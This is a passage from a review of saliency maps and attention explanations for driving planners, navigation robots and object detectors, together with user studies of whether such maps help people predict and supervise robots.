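| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Average change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of gates open | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of gates open | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 9.9% |

The change per scene fell by 54% with the strictest gates, but the error in complete scenes rose by 15%, and MTR remained more accurate than CRiTIC even after the deletion. As the researchers point out, a model that ignored all its neighbours would pass this test perfectly, so stability means little without accuracy. On the dataset's standard benchmark, which also has other targets, CRiTIC was about as accurate as MTR.

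The gates account for only part of the improvement. With every gate open, CRiTIC was still more stable than the unmodified predictors. Training with the gates evidently changed the rest of the network, perhaps leading it to give less attention to road users that the gates would block.

Another experiment trained the models on some driving locations and tested them on others. ADE was 0.28 metres higher in new locations than in familiar ones for MTR and 0.20 metres higher for CRiTIC, which the paper presents as better generalisation by CRiTIC. Most of the difference arose because CRiTIC did worse in familiar locations, where its ADE was 0.19 metres and MTR's was 0.14. In new locations CRiTIC was only slightly better, at 0.39 metres compared with 0.42, and the two models' final errors there were identical.

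A gate is more informative as an explanation than an attention weight, because a closed gate stops a road user's value from reaching the target in that layer. The gates agree only moderately with the human labels, scoring 0.37 out of a possible 1. Random guessing would score roughly 0.13 if the share of causal road users is the same as in the full dataset.

A closed gate doesn't rule out influence either. If the parked car's gate to the target is closed but its gate to the car ahead is open, information about the parked car can reach the target through the car ahead in a later layer. The network that sets the gates also takes every road user in the scene as input, so the parked car can affect whether another car's gate is open, which can change the predicted path.

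## What do camera heatmaps show about driving and navigation decisions?

Many driving networks compute a steering angle or a path directly from camera images, without using a list of road users from other software. Their heatmaps cover trees, shadows and road markings as well as cars, and any of these may have influenced the decision.

### Masking what a steering network attends to

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a network that steers using one front camera, and tests its attention maps by masking. Convolutional layers turn each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, and an attention layer weights the cells before the network computes how sharply to turn. The training and test data came from about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways in clear weather.

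The maps were usually bright in several places. Software grouped the bright areas into "blobs", blacked out one blob at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, the software removed that blob from the map shown to the user.

Some blobs had no effect. Kim and Canny sensibly explain that the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, such as a bush where a road sign would often stand, and later layers detect that there is no sign.

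The filter can hide causes of steering errors if it keeps only blobs whose removal makes the prediction worse. Suppose the human driver steered 5 degrees and the network steers 8. If masking a shadow changes the network's output to 6 degrees, the shadow affected the steering. But because masking it improved the prediction, the filter drops the shadow from the map, even though an engineer looking for faults would want to see it.

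Masking one thing at a time also misses causes when either one is enough on its own, as with the mug's handle and rim in the earlier example. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that waits to turn left while two others approach. Removing either approaching car changes nothing, because the turning car still has to wait for the other. The paper's method instead adds each car alone to an empty road and measures how far the planned path moves, which correctly shows that both matter. But this method misses cars that matter only in combination, such as a car in the next lane that prevents the planner from overtaking a slow lorry.

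### The brake light on the dashboard

An image region can affect a network's output even when the network shouldn't rely on it. Imitation learning, which trains a network to copy a driver's recorded actions, is especially prone to this problem, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

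Suppose a recording has 100 frames, the driver brakes from frame 41 to frame 60, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A network that copies the light is wrong only at frames 41 and 61, so it scores 98%. When the network drives the car itself, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of the driver braking and the light turning on. The network can therefore do well on recordings by using the light instead of the hazard.

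Tests on recordings can even favour the network that drives worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game GTA V that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's past positions. That network predicted recorded driving better, but it needed more than twice as many interventions when it drove (2.9 compared with 1.3).

A faithful heatmap for the braking output should highlight the dashboard light, and an engineer who knows the car would recognise the fault. But the map can't show whether the light is a cause or an effect of braking. It would highlight the brake lights of the car ahead just as strongly, although those are a good reason to brake.

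What a heatmap shows also depends on the method and the frame. At frame 41, where the fault would cause a crash, the dashboard light is still off. Integrated gradients with a black baseline hides dark objects, so it could leave the light out of the map for that frame. If the network received its previous action as a number, no map over the image would show the problem.

The direct test is to switch the light on and off in the image, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network brakes. De Haan and colleagues based their remedy on a similar idea. They trained one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by running the policy or by asking an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions.

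### Attributing a path to six cameras

Newer driving networks often take in six camera images that cover the car's surroundings and output a path several seconds long. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made heatmaps for three such planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. They measured how far the whole path moves so that they didn't have to choose one number from it.

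Their method cuts all six images into small regions of similar colour and treats them as a single pool. It scores a set of regions S by combining two distances:

score(S) = b × (distance between the original path and the path without S) − a × (distance between the original path and the path from S alone)

Here a and b are fixed weights. A set of regions scores well if removing it changes the path a lot and keeping only that set nearly reproduces the path. The software builds the set by repeatedly adding whatever raises the score most, first choosing among groups of neighbouring regions and then ranking the regions within each group. A region's brightness on the map shows how much it adds to the score.

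Yang and colleagues compared the maps with those from RISE, which masks random parts of the images, and EAGLE, which searches region by region and takes much longer. They used insertion tests, where higher is better, and deletion tests, where lower is better:

| Planner | RISE: insertion / deletion | Yang and colleagues | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.65 / 0.42 | 0.77 / 0.21 | 0.81 / 0.15 |
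| UniAD | 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.15 | 0.88 / 0.15 |
| GenAD | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.08 |

The paper describes its method as much closer to EAGLE than to RISE, which is true except for insertion on UniAD, where it is closer to RISE. The tests also favour methods that, like these two, search for regions by removing and keeping them. A single map takes from about 3 minutes for GenAD to 21 minutes for UniAD, which is too slow to use while driving.

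### Predicting a failure without explaining it

Yang and colleagues also asked whether the maps could be used to flag bad paths. They suspected that a planner is at risk of choosing a bad path when it relies on too little of the scene, so they reduced each map to three numbers: how concentrated it is overall, how concentrated it is within each camera's view, and how unevenly it is spread over the six cameras. They fitted a simple model to these numbers on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest.

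Given one scene where the planned path would hit something and one where it wouldn't, the model ranked the collision scene as riskier 76% to 78% of the time. Chance would be 50%, and a model that used only the number and layout of nearby objects scored 55% to 61%. Its risk estimates correlated more weakly with the path's error, at 0.30 to 0.34. Flagging the riskiest 10% of scenes caught about 40% of the worst tenth of paths, four times the rate expected by chance, but about 60% of the warnings were false.

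These "failures" were judged from recordings, by comparing each planned path with what the human driver did and where the obstacles were. No planner drove a car. A path can differ from the driver's and still be safe.

Even a reliable warning would not explain the failure. The three numbers don't measure what the bright region shows, so a map concentrated on a pedestrian and one concentrated on an advertisement can produce the same warning. Bad weather might also make the maps narrower and the paths worse, without either causing the other. The less faithful RISE maps still predicted collisions, at 64% to 73% compared with 77% for the new maps on the same scenes. To explain a bad path, an engineer would have to change the highlighted region and check whether the path improves.

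The same caution applies to comparisons between networks. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving network to spread its features over different parts of the image. Its driving score on simulated routes rose from 53 to 62 out of 100. Its maps covered 27–33% of the area of relevant objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights, up from 6–9%. The paper links the safer driving to this focus on relevant objects.

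However, the share of the highlighted area that fell on those objects stayed at about 1% to 2%. The new maps probably cover more of the objects because they highlight much more of the image. The training may well have improved the driving, but these figures are poor evidence that it did so by directing the network to the right objects.

### How rewards change attention

A driving agent can also learn by trial and error, with rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of three agents trained with different rewards. The agents receive 280 tokens rather than camera images. These tokens represent their own vehicle, nearby road users, the road, traffic lights and the planned route, so each attention weight belongs to a known part of the scene.

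| Rewards and penalties | Attention to planned route | Attention to road layout |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: collisions, leaving the road, red lights | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal: also following the route and making progress | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete: also comfort, speed limits and keeping clear of imminent collisions | 16.4% | 52.1% |

Rewarding an agent for following the route seems to make it attend to the route, which is plausible, but the researchers tested the basic agent in only 3 scenarios, compared with 50 for the other two. They also say that attention to the route rises steadily with the navigation reward. However, the minimal and complete agents have the same navigation reward, and one gives the route twice the share of attention that the other does. That share seems to depend on what else the agent is rewarded for.

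The complete agent also attended more to other road users when a collision was close. Within a single drive, the correlation between risk and this attention averaged 0.29, counting only the 31 scenarios where the risk varied enough. Pooling all moments from all 50 drives gave only 0.09, because some streets have more traffic and more risk throughout. Averaging attention over many recordings can therefore hide how it changes with risk within each one.

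Benabdelouahad and colleagues report that the complete agent had a "vigilance prior", meaning it watched other road users more closely even when there was no danger. In calm moments it gave them an average of 151% more attention than the minimal agent did. That average covers only the 16 scenarios in which the complete agent attended more, and excludes 10 in which the difference was absent or reversed. Over all 50 scenarios, attention to other road users was 5.6% for the complete agent and 4.2% for the minimal agent.

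More attention didn't make the agent safer in these scenarios. Eight of the complete agent's 50 drives ended early because it crashed or left the road, while none of the minimal agent's did. The paper attributes the differences in attention to the rewards alone, since the agents share a design, training data and random seed. Training several agents with each reward would be a better check, because agents that learn by trial and error soon meet different situations even if they start from the same seed.

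The researchers say that rewards shape how an agent distributes its attention, but they don't claim that attention explains its decisions. They suggest using attention, alongside proper safety testing, to check whether a reward had the intended effect on what the agent represents. That use is reasonable, provided nobody takes "vigilance" as a description of how the agent drives.

### Following an instruction through a building

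A robot that follows directions indoors has to use different parts of the instruction at different times. Given "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television", it should no longer rely on the pool table after passing it. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a heatmap designed to account for this.

Their method multiplies attention weights by gradients of the chosen action's score, much as Chefer and colleagues did, and keeps a separate value for each pairing of an instruction word with an image patch. The average position of the highlighted words roughly indicates which part of the instruction each camera frame relates to. Earlier frames that relate to the same part then help determine which words count most in the current map, and a filter removes isolated bright spots.

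To test faithfulness, Yao and colleagues masked the highlighted regions and measured how much less likely the robot's chosen action became. They subtracted the average effect of random masks:

corrected drop = log(p / p after masking highlighted regions) − average of log(p / p after a random mask)

Here p is the original probability of the action. If it is 0.8, and falls to 0.4 with the highlighted regions masked but only to 0.7 with random ones, the corrected drop is 0.69 − 0.13 = 0.56. These are the results for a navigation model called NaVILA on two collections of simulated routes, R2R and RxR. "Match" is the share of the highlighted area that fits objects relevant to the instruction:

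| Method | R2R: drop | R2R: match | RxR: drop | RxR: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 0.145 | 9% | 0.211 | 7% |
| TAM | 0.149 | 7% | 0.233 | 6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.177 | 36% | 0.278 | 29% |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.320 | 44% | 0.285 | 42% |

On R2R, the new maps are clearly more faithful than the others. On RxR, they barely beat Grad-CAM, and their advantage is mostly in matching relevant objects, which measures plausibility. The paper combines faithfulness and plausibility into one overall score, which hides this difference.

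The method's instruction tracking contributes little to faithfulness. On R2R, the corrected drop was 0.266 with neither tracking nor the filter, 0.278 with tracking alone and 0.308 with the filter alone.

Yao and colleagues criticise older methods for producing nearly the same map throughout a route. Maps from one of these methods, TAM, had a cosine similarity of 97% between stages, compared with 57% for their own method. But the brightest tenth of TAM's map contained only 13.5% of its total brightness, so the map was almost uniform, which is enough to explain the high similarity. The lower similarity of Yao and colleagues' maps also doesn't show that those maps are correct.

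The maps may be most useful for suggesting why a robot went wrong. One robot was told to pass a stove on its way into the dining room, but it turned towards the stove. The heatmap correctly highlighted the stove in the image and would have looked sensible on its own, but the word scores were higher for "stove" than for "passing by". This suggests that the robot gave too little weight to "passing by", though that is still a guess until somebody rewords the instruction and checks whether the robot goes past the stove.

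### Looking for concepts instead of places

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, object that saliency maps highlight only the most prominent factor, although a driving decision usually has several. This is partly due to the colour scale, since fainter factors may still have scores. They also point out that a map marks a place without showing what the network has learned to represent there. That problem is harder to fix. If the car ahead is red on the map, the network might be using the car's distance, its brake lights, or its position as a clue to where the lane goes.

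Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features. They applied it to GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. The autoencoder they chose has 256 features and uses at most 64 at a time. They interpreted features by looking at the scenes that activated them most strongly. Several features responded to a car ahead, varying by the car's distance, type and colour.

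Motzkus and Bernhard then replaced features with their average values and measured how the planner's scores changed. A feature for a car close ahead affected the score for obeying traffic lights. They think the planner learned this link because cars often queue at lights. This resembles the problem with the dashboard light. A heatmap highlighting the car ahead would not have shown which score the car affected or why.

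Switching off three features that seemed harmful raised the planner's overall driving score:

| Measure (higher is better) | All features | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The car stays on the road more often but makes less progress. The planner's score is 0.069 higher than the 0.524 it got before the researchers added the autoencoder. The choice of autoencoder alone also affects the score, since a larger one scored 0.552 with every feature on. Switching off three random features would show how much of the gain depends on which features are chosen.

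The experiment shows that switching off the three features affects the driving. The researchers chose them for their effect on the scores, and the paper doesn't establish what they represent, so in this case the method doesn't supply the concept that a heatmap lacks.

Motzkus and Bernhard also draw heatmaps for individual features and warn that these can mislead. A feature may represent the weather or lighting, which has no specific location in the image, or the car's own speed, which isn't in the image. Some of the planner's scores depend on something being absent. For example, the traffic-light score is highest when the scene has no traffic light, so the heatmap has no relevant location to mark.

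## Do heatmaps help people predict and supervise a robot?

A person who supervises a robot needs to know what it will do next and when to stop it. User studies of heatmaps measure whether people correctly predict the system's next output, spot its errors, rely on it only when it is right, and feel that they understand it. A heatmap can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged. For example, someone who sees a mug's handle highlighted in red may feel sure that the arm is about to grasp it but not notice that the gripper is too high.

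### What 68 user studies found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classification and related tasks. The review excluded studies that used video, so it contains little direct evidence about moving robots. In 47 of the studies, the researchers compared performance with and without maps:

| Effect of the maps | Share of the 47 studies |
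|---|---|
| Helped | 55.3% |
| Made no difference | 70.2% |
| Did harm | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a study can find a benefit in one condition and none in another. A tiny benefit also counts the same as a large one, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. The shares are therefore not good evidence that maps help more often than not.

How much the maps helped depended heavily on the task. They helped most consistently when people were looking for a fault in the network, such as reliance on a shortcut. Even then the benefit could be modest. For example, participants rated the faulty dog-breed classifier lower but didn't reject it.

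Three experiments by Colin and colleagues, which Müller describes, show that the type of fault matters too. In all three, participants had to predict the network's answer. Maps helped them when the network relied on a misleading cue, and when it correctly told apart two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when the network kept confusing two similar kinds of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether it was right or wrong. Müller's explanation is that a map shows where the network found its information but not how it interpreted that information. If that carries over to robots, a map could help a supervisor notice that an arm is reaching for the wrong mug, but not that it has misjudged the height of the right one.

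Maps were less useful when people had to classify images themselves with the network's help. They generally didn't make doctors more accurate at reading medical images or experts more accurate at finding mines in sonar images. They did help people learn to tell apart similar categories, such as bird species, when the maps were shown as feedback during training.

### Predicting the next output

In the best-known test of prediction, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a new photograph (*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020). For each of 14 new photographs, participants could study 12 similar pictures and how the network had classified them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of those 12 pictures, but not of the new one.

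Participants with maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps. The difference is less than one extra correct answer out of 14 photographs and is barely significant (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, 4 of them wrongly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known this, and the researchers had deliberately included many of the network's mistakes. Still, even the group with maps predicted the network's answers poorly.

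The maps had a much clearer effect on what participants thought the network used. When participants saw maps, 84% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% when they didn't. This didn't help them much with new photographs, perhaps because someone who knows that legs matter still can't tell how far the score will fall when grass hides them. Alqaraawi and colleagues also suspect that maps distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which have no particular location to highlight. Participants were about equally confident in their predictions with and without maps.

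The maps may have contributed to this poor result. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They chose it partly because most participants in a pilot study preferred its maps, and they did not report a faithfulness test. According to Sixt and colleagues, LRP was among the methods whose maps don't depend on the weights in a network's later layers. Such maps omit part of how the network decides, which makes it hard for people to learn to predict its output from them.

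### Spotting errors in driving scenes

In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used tasks closer to robotics to test how well 68 people understood Yolo-v5s, a fast object detector, in unusual road scenes. In the first task, participants clicked on the vehicles they thought the detector would find and on anything they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. In the second, they saw a detected vehicle partly covered by a patch of noise and judged whether the detector's output would change.

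Between two rounds of these tasks, all participants saw 32 scenes with the detector's hits, misses and false alarms marked in different colours. Half could also look at saliency maps. Both groups then became better at predicting false alarms and the effect of the patches, but not at telling hits from misses. The maps made no significant difference to any of these results.

Participants also stopped assuming that the detector performed as they did, but their estimates of its overall performance did not become more accurate.

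Qi and colleagues suggest that the saliency maps added nothing because people already looked at the features the detector used. They had tracked participants' eye movements, so they turned each group's gaze into a map and ran a deletion test on it. The gaze maps scored about as well as the saliency maps. Across images, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.79 in the first task and 0.53 in the second.

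The similar average scores support this explanation, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Some vehicles may be easy to make undetectable no matter which pixels the test deletes first. The two maps' scores would then correlate even if the maps highlighted different places.

Another, simpler reason the maps didn't help with misses is that a saliency map explains an output, and the detector usually produces no output for a vehicle it missed. A person supervising a self-driving car most needs to know about the pedestrians the car hasn't detected, and a map of its detections wouldn't highlight them.

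### Relying on the system to the right degree

Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made people agree with the system more often without making them more accurate. Suppose a supervisor approves or rejects 100 planned grasps, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Good grasps approved | 72 | 78 |
| Bad grasps approved | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

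Her accuracy is 82% with or without the maps, but with them she approves six more bad grasps. If a bad grasp breaks something and rejecting a good one only wastes a few seconds, the maps have made her a worse supervisor. A study therefore has to report agreement separately for the system's correct and incorrect outputs.

Some of the reviewed studies did find this kind of harm. Sayres and colleagues found that maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. In an experiment by Cau and colleagues, participants with maps agreed with the network more often when its confidence was low and less often when its confidence was high, the reverse of what they should have done. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps could increase agreement with the network whether or not it was right.

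Badly placed maps often harmed people's performance surprisingly little. For example, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. Müller thinks this is because knowing where to look doesn't help much with that task. In tasks where people have to find something, such as visual quality control, misplaced highlights made them perform worse than having no highlights. Supervising a robot in a cluttered room is probably more like quality control than like guessing ages.

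### A navigating robot in virtual reality

de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, tested heatmap-like displays on a simulated robot that drove around furniture towards a goal. The robot measured distances with a lidar, a rotating laser sensor. Its policy used the readings from 15 directions, along with the position of the goal, to choose a forward speed and a turning speed. The researchers computed the gradient of the forward speed for each reading, dropped the sign and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. Each object then got a white outline whose thickness showed the highest score among the laser beams that hit it.

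Twenty-four people watched the robot in virtual reality under four conditions: with the outlines, with the laser beams visible, with both, and with neither. In each of 48 scenes, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped. Participants then ranked five objects by importance to the robot.

The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between participants' rankings and the correct one was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without. Five objects form ten pairs, so participants put about 7.6 pairs in the right order with the outlines and 7.1 without. Showing the laser beams had no significant effect.

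De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that the outlines improved people's objective understanding of the robot. But the "correct" ranking came from the same scores that set the outlines' thickness, so the task tested whether people could read the display. The small size of the improvement is more surprising, since the outlines showed people the answer. The researchers mention that some outlines differed too little to tell apart and that hidden objects could tie at zero. Participants without outlines seem to have done fairly well by assuming that objects close to the robot or in its way mattered most.

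Participants also rated how well they felt they could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was doing, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.6 with neither display, 5.5 with the outlines, 5.5 with the laser beams and 5.6 with both. The laser beams raised these ratings as much as the outlines did, although they didn't improve the rankings. Neither display significantly affected answers to a question about whether participants could trust the robot to the right degree.

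The study measured how predictable the robot felt, but nobody had to predict its next movement or decide whether to stop it. The researchers also didn't test whether the scores were faithful. They explained only the robot's forward speed, so an object that made it swerve without slowing down could have a thin outline. A stricter study would pause the robot in front of a chair and have participants predict which side it will pass on, then whether it would take the same path with the chair removed.

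### How the display changes the judgement

The same saliency scores can lead people to different judgements depending on how they are drawn. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether Grad-CAM maps were well aligned with an object in a photograph. The researchers drew the maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that show only the pixels above a chosen threshold.

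The way the saliency map was drawn significantly affected people's answers. A mask removes differences in score that a heatmap shows. If a mug's handle scores 0.9 and the table behind it 0.6, a mask with a threshold of 0.5 shows both as equally important, and one with a threshold of 0.7 hides the table. An engineer who adjusts the threshold until the picture looks right can therefore make the same network seem to respond to the handle alone or to the table as well.

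Zhao and colleagues also found that people were more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little. This favours Grad-CAM's large blobs, which Draelos and Carin's online workers often found more focused on the object. People were also more likely to accept maps whose values were nearly all high or low. Increasing the contrast might therefore make a map more convincing without adding information.

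These results concern only plausibility, and there is weaker evidence that the way a map is displayed affects performance. In a study that Müller cites, only the more experienced radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Another study found no difference between heatmaps and maps that blur the unimportant areas.

### When untrained users picked the better network

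The original Grad-CAM paper contains the most encouraging result. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, without saying which was which. They used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers couldn't judge the networks by their accuracy on them. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

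The workers identified the better network from the maps alone. But they did nearly as well with guided backpropagation, even though its maps can look much the same for a trained network and a random one. The workers may simply have preferred the network whose maps showed the object more clearly. That rule works if the more accurate network also produces the clearer maps, as it did here, but one pair of networks isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The rule would fail for a network that gets the right answer from a shortcut and has a map that happens to cover the object.

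Choosing between two networks is also easier than supervising one, because a general impression from many maps can be enough to choose, whereas supervision requires predicting how the network will respond to a particular scene. The workers did not have to predict which photographs AlexNet would get wrong.

Selvaraju and colleagues checked faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and measuring how much the class score changed. Guided Grad-CAM's maps matched these changes better than guided backpropagation's did, with rank correlations of 0.261 and 0.168, but neither method's maps matched them closely.

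*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which modifies the method, also claims to measure trust. Thirteen people with no knowledge of the field compared a map from each method for 250 photographs and chose the one that better described the object. They preferred the new method by about two to one. Both maps explained the same network, so the votes can't show whether the participants trusted it the right amount.

Faithful maps don't guarantee better supervision either. Qi and colleagues used a method designed for object detectors and measured its faithfulness, but the maps didn't help people more than seeing the detector's outputs alone. To test whether maps help people supervise a robot arm, researchers could stop recordings just before the gripper closes and ask people whether to let it continue. One group would see no map, one the real map, and one a map from a different attempt. If the last two groups approved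 equally many bad grasps, the real map would be reassuring people without helping them spot failures.
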